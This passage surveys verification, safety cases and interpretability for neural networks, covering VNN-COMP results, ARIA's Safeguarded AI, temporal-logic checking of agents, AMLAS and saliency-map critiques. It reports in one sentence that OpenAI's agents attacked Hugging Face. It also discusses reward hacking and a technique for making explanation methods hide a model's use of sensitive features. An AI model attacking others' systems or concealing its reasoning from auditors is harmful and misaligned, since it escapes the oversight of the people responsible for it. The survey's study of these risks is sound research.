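VNN-COMP, an annual competition for verifiers, began in 2020 and quickly became the main way to compare them. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. Twelve teams took part in 2021, according to Bak, Liu and Johnson (2021) in *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)*. VeriNet came second in 2021 and third in 2022, and a tool from Kumar's group at Oxford also finished near the top in 2021. The American-led tool α,β-CROWN won in both years.

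The competition's networks and properties became larger and more complex every year, according to *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)* (2023). By 2022 the networks included VGG16, the largest in Huang and colleagues' experiments. *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (2022) reports that VeriNet solved six of the first eleven VGG16 problems, taking between 11 and 742 seconds on each, while α,β-CROWN solved all eleven in at most 164 seconds each.

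By 2026 neither Oxford nor Imperial entered a team. The only British entry was the University of Kent's Bright, developed by Max Peeperkorn and Elena Botoeva, who was the first author of the Venus paper. The table compares Bright with three other tools on the 3,373 problems in the main track.

| Tool | Led from | Place | Problems solved | Proofs | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | Illinois | 1st | 3,164 | 1,982 | 1,182 |
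| Vibecheck | Stony Brook | 2nd | 3,108 | 1,947 | 1,161 |
| Bright | Kent | 7th | 2,048 | 1,026 | 1,022 |
| SuperSimple | Aachen | 9th | 1,551 | 544 | 1,007 |

Bright solved the fifth-highest number of problems, but it handles only some types of network and entered fewer than half of the problem sets. SuperSimple is a deliberately basic tool that tries a standard attack and then calculates bounds without splitting. It found 85% as many counterexamples as the winner but only 27% as many proofs, which suggests that more elaborate methods help mainly with proofs. Vibecheck's developers had Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, write it over two months.

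### How far verification reaches

The winner solved 94% of the problems. That figure is high partly because proposers want problems that distinguish between tools, so they avoid most of those that no tool could solve in the time available.

Six image classifiers that their developer trained to be easy to verify are a better guide. The training method is partly British, since Bunel, Kumar and Lomuscio are among its authors. The table gives α,β-CROWN's results for four of the classifiers, with a limit of 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 images. An ε of 2/255 allows each pixel value to change by up to 2.

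| Images and ε | Network | Labelled correctly | Correct and proved robust | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |

Increasing the permitted change from 2 to 8 reduces the share of images proved robust from about two-thirds to about one-third, and ordinary accuracy also falls sharply. The wide network labels more images correctly than the standard one, but the verifier can prove fewer of them robust and runs out of time on twice as many. Engineers who want proofs may therefore have to use a smaller or less accurate network.

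Researchers have also verified properties of transformers, the type of network behind current language models, but only very small ones. The competition's vision transformers have two or three layers and at most 76,000 weights, and they classify only about 60% of small photographs correctly. Their designers simplified them to make proofs possible.

Verification tools can be wrong. In the 2026 competition, the fourth-placed tool gave an incorrect answer, or failed to supply a valid counterexample, on 94 problems. Many verification algorithms also assume exact arithmetic, but a computer running the network rounds at every step, so a property proved for the exact network could fail by a tiny margin in the real one. The competition's organisers hope eventually to require each tool to output a proof that a separate program can check.

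### Objections to this research

An obvious objection is that these networks are small. GPT-3 has over a thousand times as many weights as VGG16 and about two million times as many as the transformers in the competition. The VGG16 problems are also easier than the network's size suggests, since some allow changes to only a single pixel. Faster computers alone are unlikely to make these methods work on models as large as GPT-3, because the number of cases to check can double with each unstable unit.

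Critics also object that the properties concern pixels and not harm. A proof of local robustness doesn't help when it snows, or when the network misclassifies the original photograph. This objection is weaker when a network's inputs have a physical meaning. A long-standing set of verification problems uses ACAS Xu, 45 small networks that recommend turns to help aircraft avoid collisions. Their five inputs include the distance and speed of the other aircraft, so a verifier can prove, for example, that a network never advises "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. The original proof attempts took anywhere from seconds to days, and some never finished. The 2026 competition allowed 116 seconds for each.

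However, nobody can write a formal specification for most of the tasks people give to AI systems, such as labelling images. In *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?*, Tambon, Laberge and colleagues (2021) reviewed 217 papers published between 2015 and 2020, with a focus on transport. They found that no method existed for an outside body to certify in writing that a machine learning system meets its requirements. Conventional standards assume that engineers write rules and check the code against them, but a learned system gets its rules from data. The papers they reviewed also used a narrow range of datasets and model types.

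Marco Casadio, Ekaterina Komendantskaya and colleagues proposed a set of competition problems about chatbot safety, one part of which involves recognising when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine. A language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and a small network with one hidden layer classifies it. The researchers generate paraphrases of a question, find the smallest box that contains the resulting points, and use a verifier to try to prove that the network gives every point in the box the same label. A successful proof covers every point in the box, but the box may leave out paraphrases that nobody generated and may include points that correspond to sentences with a different meaning.

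Few of these researchers were aiming at frontier models, and their examples were mostly vehicles, aircraft and small image classifiers. The closest they came to a frontier model was VGG16, which was among the best image classifiers of 2014. There is evidence that other industries use these tools. The aerospace company Collins has contributed problems about predicting when aircraft parts will wear out, and Safe Intelligence, a company that grew out of Lomuscio's research, helped pay for the 2026 competition. But there is no public evidence that any developer has used the tools to verify a frontier model.

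### The case for guaranteed-safe AI

Some researchers think formal proof can still help with very capable AI, if people stop trying to prove properties of the network itself. The fullest statement of this view is *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, including Alessandro Abate of Oxford. They propose three components: a mathematical model of the part of the world the system affects, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that uses the model to check whether the system's actions meet the specification.

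When an AI system proposes settings for an electricity grid, engineers don't need to understand how it chose them if a proof shows that, according to a trusted model of the grid, the voltages will stay within limits. The AI system can also search for the proof, even if the system is large and untrustworthy, because checking a proof is far easier than finding one. Anyone can check the three cases in the toy example, even if it took a long search to decide where to split.

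This approach answers the objection about size well, and it lets researchers state properties about voltages or collisions instead of pixels. It helps much less with specification, since somebody still has to write the model and decide what counts as harm. That is feasible for a power grid but seems much harder for a chatbot, whose harmful effects depend on what a reader believes and does next.

The British government has funded work on the idea through its Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which supports risky research. ARIA's £59 million Safeguarded AI programme began in 2024 with Dalrymple as director. An early funding notice, Innovate UK KTN's *Safeguarded AI*, described the goal as a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would assess and reduce the risks of other AI agents. The programme aimed for quantitative guarantees like those people expect of nuclear power and passenger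 aircraft.

In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained why he had cancelled the programme's £18 million competition to develop the necessary machine learning. Commercial models had improved faster than he expected, and he thought they would soon have many of the required abilities anyway. He had also come to think that probably none of the applicants would be chosen. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the agency later dropped the planned second phase of applications in physical systems and moved the programme's focus to cybersecurity. Dalrymple became an adviser, and his colleague Nora Ammann took over as director.

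In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan of May 2026, Ammann concedes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The £18 million now goes towards open-source tools that would let large numbers of AI agents write formal models and proofs. Ammann expects trust to depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, so part of the programme studies how people can write and check these. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

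Dalrymple has become more cautious. He warned in an interview with the *Guardian* that complete guarantees of reliability may not arrive in time, and he recommended technical work to control and limit the damage (reported in Storyboard18, *World running out of time for AI safety*, January 2026).

In its latest funding call, opened in September 2026, ARIA asks teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs, using AI for much of the work. A separate team then tries to break the software. This goal is more achievable than the gatekeeper, because programmers know how to specify what a firewall should do. A verified firewall limits what a hostile AI system can break into, but its proof does not cover how that system will behave.

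British universities are well represented among the programme's projects, as lists published by ARIA show.

| University | Leaders | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Edinburgh | Ohad Kammar | Core mathematical representation for the programme |
| UCL | Fabio Zanasi | Diagrams for reasoning about probabilistic processes |
| Oxford | Alessandro Abate | Formal certification of AI agents |
| York | Radu Calinescu | Modelling and verifying systems with random behaviour |
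| Southampton, Heriot-Watt and Strathclyde | Ekaterina Komendantskaya and Robert Atkey | Logic for verified machine learning |
| Manchester | Nicola Gambino | A common mathematical semantics |
| Kent | Vineet Rajani and Dominic Orchard | Analysing probabilistic programs |

Oxford researchers also led two of the nine teams working on applications, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). ARIA has let those first-phase projects run to their scheduled end.

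All of this work is intended to be relevant to frontier AI, which was true of very little verification research before 2023. But most of the projects in the table are about the mathematics of programs and probability, and only those led by Abate and by Komendantskaya and Atkey are clearly about verifying learned systems. The programme has drawn more on Britain's long tradition in the theory of computation than on the tools that Oxford and Imperial built for neural networks.

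## Assuring robots and other autonomous systems

To assure a whole autonomous system, engineers have to consider how it senses, decides and acts, and where it will operate. Even if a verifier has proved that no small change to a camera image can make a car's network miss a particular cyclist, the car may still hit the cyclist because its planning software reacts too late or its brakes are worn. Groups at Liverpool, Manchester and Oxford concentrated on how systems make decisions, which is the easiest part to state in logic. Researchers at York studied how to use different kinds of evidence to argue that a system is safe enough to use.

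### A junction in temporal logic

A model checker is a program that examines every state a system can reach and reports any that breaks a rule. Engineers often write the rule in temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. The operator □ means "at every moment from now on" and ◇ means "at some moment". The rule that a vehicle never enters an occupied junction becomes:

□ ¬(enter ∧ occupied)

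Here ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and". Suppose an agent controls the vehicle with a single instruction, to enter if it believes the junction is clear and otherwise wait. Its belief may be wrong, so there are four cases to check.

| Junction | Agent's belief | Action | Enters an occupied junction? | Enters without believing it clear? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | Clear | Enter | No | No |
| Clear | Occupied | Wait | No | No |
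| Occupied | Occupied | Wait | No | No |
| Occupied | Clear | Enter | Yes | No |

The model checker would return the last row as a counterexample, although the agent followed its instruction and the mistake was in its perception. If B means "the agent believes", a rule about beliefs holds in every row:

□ (enter ⇒ B clear)

To derive the original rule, an engineer adds the assumption □ (B clear ⇒ ¬occupied). If the agent enters only when it believes the junction is clear, and believes this only when the junction is not occupied, it never enters an occupied junction. A model checker can prove the rule about beliefs from the agent's program, but the assumption concerns cameras and neural networks and needs other evidence.

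Rules that sound equivalent can permit different behaviour. "Never enter while believing the junction is occupied" would allow an agent that hasn't looked, and so has no belief, to drive straight in. An agent that waits forever breaks neither rule, so engineers usually also require that something good eventually happens, such as the agent entering the junction (◇ enter). That requirement fails if the traffic never stops, so it needs an assumption that the traffic eventually will.

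### Checking the agent's own program

Louise Dennis and Michael Fisher developed this approach at Liverpool and later at Manchester. In *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (2013), they and their colleagues divide a vehicle's software into a control system, which handles continuous quantities such as speed, and an agent, which makes the choices a human pilot or operator would otherwise make. Engineers had often modelled both together as a hybrid automaton, a set of modes, each with equations for the vehicle's motion. Checking such a model becomes very slow when the decisions are complicated, and the result applies to the model, not to the software that will run.

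In the Liverpool approach, a programmer writes the agent in a language such as Gwendolen, with explicit beliefs, goals and plans. Another program converts sensor readings into statements the agent can use, such as "at the junction" in place of precise coordinates. A model checker called AJPF then runs the agent's actual code, returning to each branching point until it has tried every path. It also tries every combination of perceptions the agent could receive, so a proof holds whatever the sensors report. However, the number of combinations grows quickly, and some reported failures may depend on combinations that never occur in practice. Engineers can rule out those combinations with extra assumptions, which they have to state openly.

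One of the group's examples is a robot searching collapsed buildings after an earthquake. Its rule uses I for "the agent intends" and ∨ for "or":

B found_human ⇒ ◇ (B is_free ∨ I make_free)

If the robot believes it has found a trapped person, it must eventually either believe the person is free or intend to free them. The robot could satisfy this rule and still fail to move the rubble. Dennis and colleagues accept this and say their guarantees cover a system's decisions, not its effects on the world. They argue that nobody can exhaustively verify a robot together with its surroundings, and that attempts to do so hide assumptions from users inside a model.

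This is a good defence when the sensors and controls are already reliable, as they may be on a satellite, another of their examples. It is weaker for cars, where perception is often the hard part. In the 2016 crash, the driving system mistook a white trailer for bright sky. A verified agent that made the same mistake could have driven on without breaking any rule about its beliefs.

The approach is still in use. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) recommends it for robots in dangerous places, partly because the checking happens in advance and doesn't slow the robot down. It also suggests translating the proved properties into ordinary language, so that people without training in logic can check them against what the system is supposed to do.

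This kind of model checker has to read the agent's beliefs and plans in its program. It cannot check a neural network trained to choose actions, because the network contains no explicit list of them.

### Turning a rule into a reward

Mohammadhosein Hasanbeig, Alessandro Abate and Daniel Kroening at Oxford dealt with agents that learn. In *Logically-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2018) and later papers, a designer writes the task in temporal logic and a program derives the reward from it. Suppose a delivery vehicle has to collect a parcel, then take it to a depot, and never enter an occupied junction:

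◇ (parcel ∧ ◇ depot) ∧ □ ¬(enter ∧ occupied)

The method works roughly as follows:

1. Translate the formula into an automaton, a small machine that tracks progress. Here it starts at "no parcel", moves to "carrying" and then to "delivered". Entering an occupied junction at any point sends it permanently to "failed".
2. Combine the automaton with the environment, so that the agent's current state includes both its position and its progress. At the same crossroads, the right turning depends on whether the parcel is on board.
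3. Give a reward whenever the automaton is in an accepting state, which here is "delivered".
4. Train the agent by ordinary reinforcement learning.

Some tasks are harder to track because the automaton has to guess. For example, if the vehicle must eventually park and stay parked forever, its past can't show that it has parked for the last time. *Sample Efficient Model-free Reinforcement Learning from LTL Specifications with Optimality Guarantees* (2023) describes limit-deterministic Büchi automata, which confine guessing to an initial part. The agent can then learn when to make the guess, as it learns any other action.

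The aim is to guarantee that learning converges on the behaviour most likely to satisfy the formula. This is weaker than a guarantee of safety. If other drivers are so erratic that no behaviour can satisfy the formula more than 95% of the time, the learned behaviour will still fail at least 5% of the time.

The standard convergence argument also assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, that what happens next depends only on the current state and action, and that the agent keeps trying every action in every state. The automaton also needs correct information about when the junction is occupied, which is the same perception problem that Dennis and Fisher set aside.

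Another condition concerns the discount factor, the number a reward is multiplied by for each step of delay. Suppose a short route takes 2 steps and succeeds 90% of the time, while a longer one takes 20 steps and always succeeds. With a discount factor of 0.9, the short route is worth 0.73 and the long one 0.12, so the agent learns to take the risk. With 0.999, the values are 0.90 and 0.98, and it learns the safe route. Oura, Sakakibara and Ushio (2020) show in *Reinforcement Learning of Control Policy for Linear Temporal Logic Specifications* that their similar method can learn an optimal policy when the discount factor is close enough to one. How close it must be depends on the environment, which the designer may not know in advance.

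A guarantee of this kind covers only the agent's behaviour after training. During training the agent may enter occupied junctions many times, which is acceptable in a simulator but not on a road. The Oxford group later worked on more cautious exploration and on using neural networks for larger problems, although the usual convergence proofs don't extend to neural networks.

The approach helps with reward hacking, because driving laps of an empty car park doesn't satisfy a formula about delivering a parcel. But the designer still has to think of everything that belongs in the formula, and the one above has nothing about pedestrians.

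### Safety cases and York's method for learned components

Engineers have to combine a proof about an agent's decisions with evidence about sensors, brakes and maintenance. They often do this in a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use and environment. The main claim might be that a driverless shuttle is acceptably safe on a campus route. Engineers divide this into claims about each hazard, then divide those further until test results, proofs or inspection records can support each one.

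Britain formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Other British industries adopted them later. Researchers at York developed Goal Structuring Notation, which presents a safety case's claims and evidence as a diagram. Evidence from 2014 suggests that three-quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case in this notation.

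Safety cases suit machine learning because they don't prescribe the type of evidence. The main standard for aircraft software requires tests of every condition that contributes to a decision in the code, but a neural network has no such written conditions. A newer automotive standard covers hazards that arise when nothing has malfunctioned, but Tambon and colleagues found that it gave no strict criteria for problems such as adversarial examples or inputs unlike the training data.

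Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, set out York's method for building the part of a safety case that concerns a learned component. It has six stages:

1. **Scoping.** Engineers start from the hazards of the whole system and decide what the component must do to control them. In York's example, when a car is 50 metres from a crossing, its detector must identify pedestrians on or near the crossing in their correct positions. The duty may be lighter if another sensor or a person provides a backup.
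2. **Requirements.** They translate this duty into something measurable. For example, each box the detector draws around a pedestrian must be no more than 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that would contain the whole person.
3. **Data.** They specify what the data must contain, collect it and check it against the specification. For this detector, that might include people in wheelchairs and crossings at night.
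4. **Learning.** They train a model and test it during development.
5. **Verification.** They check the trained model against the requirements from the second stage.
6. **Deployment.** They install the model in the system and test it there.

At the end of each stage, the engineers fill in a template argument. After a failure at any stage, they may have to return to an earlier one, for example to collect more data or rewrite a requirement. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which applies AMLAS to an emergency braking system for pedestrians, counts 34 pieces of safety evidence that the process produces.

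The requirement about boxes shows how difficult the second stage is. A detector that never draws a box would satisfy it, so engineers also need a limit on missed pedestrians. The method does not ensure that they will notice a missing requirement like this, but writing out the argument gives a reviewer a better chance of finding it.

AMLAS covers only the learned component and assumes that someone else has correctly worked out the safety requirements for the whole system. It is mainly for supervised learning from a fixed dataset, and Hawkins and colleagues say only that reinforcement learning "may also benefit" from it.

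### The Trustworthy Autonomous Systems programme

The largest public investment in this area was the Trustworthy Autonomous Systems programme, run by EPSRC. *New trustworthy autonomous systems projects launched*, from UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), which oversees the research councils, gives the total as £33 million. King's College London's *Trusted Autonomous Systems Hub* divides this into £11.7 million for a central hub and about £3 million for each of seven research projects, known as nodes. Southampton led the hub with Nottingham and King's College London. UKRI announced the leaders of six of the nodes in 2020.

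| Node | Lead university | Leader |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Bristol | Shane Windsor |
| Governance and regulation | Edinburgh | Subramanian Ramamoorthy |
| Resilience | York | Radu Calinescu |
| Security | Lancaster | Neeraj Suri |
| Trust | Heriot-Watt | Helen Hastie |
| Verifiability | Leicester | Mohammad Reza Mousavi |

The seventh node was on responsibility, according to the Edinburgh Futures Institute.

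Ramamoorthy himself researched robot learning, but his node dealt largely with how to govern autonomous systems. Edinburgh Centre for Robotics' *ECR Staff to lead Research Nodes* describes plans for a software engineering framework to support governance, tools for regulators and developers, and a study of how and why these systems fail. The team intended to try the framework on mobile robots and in health and social care.

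Southampton announced the hub on 4 June 2020, a week after OpenAI published its paper on GPT-3. The University of Southampton's *Southampton based hub to lead UK research on Trustworthy Autonomous Systems* (2020) gives driverless cars, drones, robots, smart devices and automated software as examples of autonomous systems. The programme's founding documents were about machines built for particular tasks, although a language model could have counted as automated software.

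### Safety cases for frontier models

AMLAS begins with a description of the system's operating environment. For a pedestrian detector, that might be a set of roads, speeds and weather conditions, but for a general-purpose language model it includes anything a user might type and, if the model can use tools, much of the internet. Model checking also requires a precise rule, such as staying out of an occupied junction, and few of the things people want from a chatbot are that precise.

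Even so, AI companies and governments have adopted the safety case. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) proposed it for company policies and government regulation, citing its use in aviation and nuclear power. According to Feakins and colleagues, the British government's AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute) made safety cases a research topic in 2024, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included them in their safety frameworks.

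These safety cases partly avoid the problem of an undefined environment by starting from a particular harm. One of the institute's templates, for example, is for arguing that a model is unable to help with serious cyberattacks. That argument can work while a model is weak, but a more capable model needs an argument that its safeguards will hold or that it won't misuse its abilities.

The safety case is a British idea, but it came mainly from industrial regulation, not computing departments. Another early proposal, by Joshua Clymer and colleagues, justified safety cases by pointing to their use in six British industries. Buhl and colleagues took their definition from the Ministry of Defence, and AMLAS uses the same one. York contributed the notation and much of the academic literature. The people who brought the idea to frontier AI worked elsewhere, including at the Centre for the Governance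 of AI, which began inside Oxford's FHI. No frontier developer appears to have applied AMLAS itself.

Feakins and his co-authors, all at York, think that safety cases for frontier AI have adopted too little of the method used in safety engineering. Safety engineers begin a safety case at the design stage and continue it until the system is retired. Feakins and his co-authors found that safety cases for frontier AI mostly justify releasing a finished model on the grounds that tests have not revealed dangerous behaviour. Nobody accepts an aircraft engine on that basis alone, since the argument for its safety also rests on decisions made throughout its development. They also point to a draft argument in which test evidence is used to claim that a model poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack, without an explanation of why the evidence supports the claim.

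Much of this criticism seems right, but engine designers know a great deal about how metal fatigues, whereas nobody can yet say with similar confidence which training decisions make a model deceptive. Feakins and colleagues themselves doubt that formal methods will cope with general-purpose networks. They also note that if the possible harm is human extinction, even a tiny probability can make the calculated risk infinite. They respond with the British legal principle that operators must reduce risk until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth. It's hard to see how this helps, because no cost is disproportionate to an infinite harm.

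OpenAI has since extended the idea to training. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which it published in September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unexpected behaviour. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that the guidelines might not be enough, but would be far ahead of current practice if OpenAI fully implemented them.

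Covering training as well as release is close to what Feakins and colleagues had asked for that March. The timing isn't good evidence that York influenced OpenAI, because the company had a more pressing reason to change its procedures after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July. By November, OpenAI reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had introduced safety cases and that its new requirements were slowing releases. The reviewers it names are its own Safety Advisory Group and a committee of its foundation's board, whereas the operator of a British nuclear plant has to satisfy an outside regulator.

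## Explaining what a network has learned

Suppose a pedestrian detector finds nearly everyone in its test images, but almost all of those people are on marked crossings. The detector may have learned to respond to the white stripes rather than to the people. Interpretability researchers try to catch mistakes like this.

Researchers pursue three aims. Some try to explain a single output, for example by finding which parts of a photograph led to the label "pedestrian". Others ask what information a model stores, such as whether its internal values record which way the person is walking. The most ambitious aim is to work out the mechanism, the steps that lead from the input to the answer.

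Any of these methods can produce a plausible explanation that has little to do with the network's computation. A good test is to use the explanation to predict the effect of changing the image or the network, then make the change and check the prediction.

### Maps of important pixels

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, start with a very simple classifier, whose score for a class is a weighted sum of the pixel values. Its weights show how much each pixel matters. A deep network is far from a weighted sum, but close to a particular image I₀ it behaves roughly like one:

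S_c(I) ≈ wᵀI + b, where w = ∂S_c/∂I at I₀

Here S_c is the score for class c before softmax, b is a constant, and each entry of w is the rate at which the score changes as one pixel value changes. The saliency map M shows the size of that rate at each pixel (i, j), using the largest of the three colour channels k:

M(i, j) = maxₖ |w(i, j, k)|

One backward pass through the network gives all the rates, using the same calculation that adjusts weights during training. The Oxford group tested the maps in a 2013 competition to draw boxes around objects. Their network, trained only on image labels, had an error rate of 46.4%, compared with 29.9% for the winner, which was also trained on example boxes.

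This result shows that the maps often fall on the right object, but not that they explain the network's decision. If a network recognises boats by the water around them, an accurate map should highlight the water and would therefore do badly in the competition.

Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, raise a more basic objection. If the score really is a weighted sum, such as 3x₁ + x₂, the rates are 3 and 1 for every image, so the map reveals nothing about the image in front of the user. They propose deleting parts of the image and watching the output. Their program searches for a mask m, with values near 1 where it keeps the image and near 0 where it deletes it, that minimises:

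λ‖1 − m‖₁ + f_c(Φ(x₀; m))

The first term is the amount deleted, multiplied by a weight λ. The second is the network's probability for class c after the deletion. Φ deletes a region by blurring it or by filling it with noise or a constant colour. If the amount deleted is measured as a share of the image and λ is 1, deleting a tenth of the image to lower the probability from 0.9 to 0.1 gives a total of 0.2. Deleting half the image to lower it to 0.05 gives 0.55, so the search selects the smaller deletion.

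The search resembles an adversarial attack, and at first it behaved like one. In one photograph, it added sharp artificial marks to the sky instead of deleting the pole that the network had recognised. Fong and Vedaldi made such marks less likely by using a coarse, smooth mask and shifting it slightly at random during the search.

These explanations are easy to check by blurring part of a picture and measuring how the network's output changes. Another method had highlighted the back bumper of a truck, but blurring a box around the bumper raised the network's probability for "truck" from 0.717 to 0.850. In a picture labelled "chocolate sauce", the mask covered a spoon and not the jar of sauce, and blurring each in turn confirmed that the spoon mattered more. The training pictures of chocolate sauce seemed to contain more spoons than jars. Relying on the spoon is the kind of mistake that worries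 the reviewer of the pedestrian detector.

The method was less good at locating objects. The point it marked as most important fell on the right object 37% of the time, compared with 51% for the best rival. Fong and Vedaldi had expected a modest result, since the smallest region that matters may be only part of an object or something beside it. The result also depends on how the program removes parts of the image, because a network may respond to a blurred patch as well as to the missing object.

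### Maps that ignore the network

By 2018 there were many saliency methods, and people often chose between them by looking at the maps they produced. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, most of them at Google, tested whether the maps depended on what the network had learned. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, one layer after another from the output back to the input, and drew the maps again.

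| Method | How it makes a map | Effect of random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Rate of change of the score at each pixel | Map changes |
| GradCAM | Rates of change at the last convolutional layer | Map changes |
| Guided backpropagation | Gradient, with negative values set to zero on the way back | Almost no change |
| Guided GradCAM | Product of GradCAM and guided backpropagation | Almost no change |
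| Gradient × input, integrated gradients | Gradients multiplied by pixel values | Signs change, but the picture looks similar |

The gradient method, which differs from the Oxford method only in details of display, passed, and so did GradCAM. Guided backpropagation and guided GradCAM failed. The methods in the last row had mixed results, because multiplying by the pixel values makes the object's shape visible regardless of what the network has learned.

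In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on shuffled labels, which the networks could only memorise. Guided backpropagation still highlighted sensible-looking parts of handwritten digits. Its maps also resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines shapes and learns nothing. A user who sees a crisp outline of a bird can therefore believe that the network has found the bird when the outline comes almost entirely from the photograph.

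Aravindh Mahendran and Vedaldi, at Oxford, had noticed part of the problem earlier. Adebayo and colleagues credit them with showing that some of these methods produce much the same map whichever unit they are supposed to explain.

Later studies disagree about how much the tests prove. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results depend on the images. In its modified tests, where each image contained two objects but only one determined the label, guided backpropagation passed as well as the plain gradient did. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that every method that left the gradients unmodified responded to random weights. Researchers still use the tests, for example in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025). But passing them is a low standard, because a map can depend on the weights and still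 explain the network's output incorrectly.

In *You Shouldn't Trust Me* (2020), Dimanov, Bhatt and colleagues at Cambridge altered a trained model so that many popular explanation methods gave misleading ratings of how much each input mattered, with little change in the model's accuracy. Someone could use this technique to conceal a model's use of a sensitive feature such as sex.

A toy example shows how this is possible. Suppose a lending model receives an applicant's sex as 0 or 1, and its score is flat near both values but jumps halfway between them. The gradient of the score with respect to sex is then zero for every real applicant, although switching 0 to 1 might turn an approval into a refusal. An auditor could expose this toy model by making that switch, but the Cambridge attack worked on several kinds of explanation. An auditor who relies on these methods is therefore trusting the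 company that trained the model.

In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani studied how an explanation can closely match a model's outputs but still hide its biases, which may lead users to trust a model they should reject.

### Explanations made of concepts

Another approach is to build a model around concepts that people already use. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), by Pang Wei Koh and colleagues in the United States, defines a model of the form f(g(x)). For an X-ray x of a knee, g predicts concepts such as "bone spurs present", and f predicts the severity of arthritis from those concepts alone. A doctor can see which concepts led to the prediction, correct any that are wrong and get a new prediction.

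Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues at Cambridge found that the bottleneck could leak information beyond the concepts. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021), they trained models with only one concept. If the predicted severity depended on that concept alone, no model should do much better than one given the concept's true value. For the tenth concept on their list, the model given the true value had a typical error of 0.80 on the severity scale. A model that learned f and g together had an error of 0.44, almost as low as the 0.42 it achieved with all ten concepts.

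The extra information got through because the concept layer holds numbers rather than yes-or-no values. Values of 0.81 and 0.84 might both mean "bone spurs present", but training can use the difference between them to encode something else about the X-ray. When Margeloiu and colleagues trained f and g separately, the error was 0.79, so the leak had largely gone.

They also drew saliency maps for models that identify birds, and found that the maps for "leg color" did not highlight the legs. This is weaker evidence because saliency methods may be unsuited to the task, as they acknowledge, and because every bird of a species in their data had the same concept labels, so the whole bird was a good clue to its leg colour.

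Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, addressed a different weakness, which is that a short list of concepts often leaves out information the task needs. Their Cambridge-led project gives each concept two lists of numbers, c⁺ for when it is present and c⁻ for when it is absent. The model estimates the probability p that the concept is present, then passes on a mixture:

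c = p × c⁺ + (1 − p) × c⁻

If the model gives "white wings" a probability p of 0.1 but an expert can see that the wings are white, the expert sets p to 1 and the model uses c⁺. The program makes random corrections of this kind during training so that the model learns to respond to them.

On celebrity photographs labelled with only six concepts, the new model was about five percentage points more accurate than a similar network trained without concepts. Its answers also improved when experts corrected its concepts. A hybrid design, which added unlabelled units beside the concepts, was accurate too, but correcting its concepts made little difference to its answers.

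However, the new model also tolerated a few wrong corrections. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues suggest this is because even the wrong list carries useful information about the task. In their bird experiment, the lists for "white wings" also grouped birds by species. The design therefore includes the leak that Margeloiu and colleagues criticised, and a user who reads "white wings: yes" sees only part of what the model used to name the bird.

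*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) proposes a way to prevent this leakage. Its method also trains the model to predict each internal value from the concept it represents, which discourages that value from carrying other information.

Mateja Jamnik and Adrian Weller co-authored all three Cambridge papers, on misleading explanations, leaking concepts and the new design. The group was unusual in testing the kind of explanation it was also trying to build.

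### Explanations as a debate

Toni's group at Imperial objected that most explanations are flat, meaning that they list the inputs that counted for and against an answer but show little of how the network got from those inputs to the answer. *Deep Argumentative Explanations* (2020) instead presents a network's prediction as a chain of arguments that support or attack one another.

If a network judges a film review containing the phrase "not dull", a flat explanation might list "dull" as evidence for a bad review and "not" as evidence for a good one. In an argumentative explanation, "dull" could support an intermediate argument that the reviewer was bored, while "not" attacks that argument, so the reader sees how the two words combine.

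The method takes the strength of each argument from quantities the network computes, and requires those strengths to follow sensible rules of debate. A typical rule is that an attack should weaken its target. Checking these rules shows whether the explanation is coherent, but a coherent explanation could still describe the network wrongly. A more demanding test would suppress the units behind the argument "the reviewer was bored" and see whether the verdict changes as the debate predicts.

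### What information a model stores

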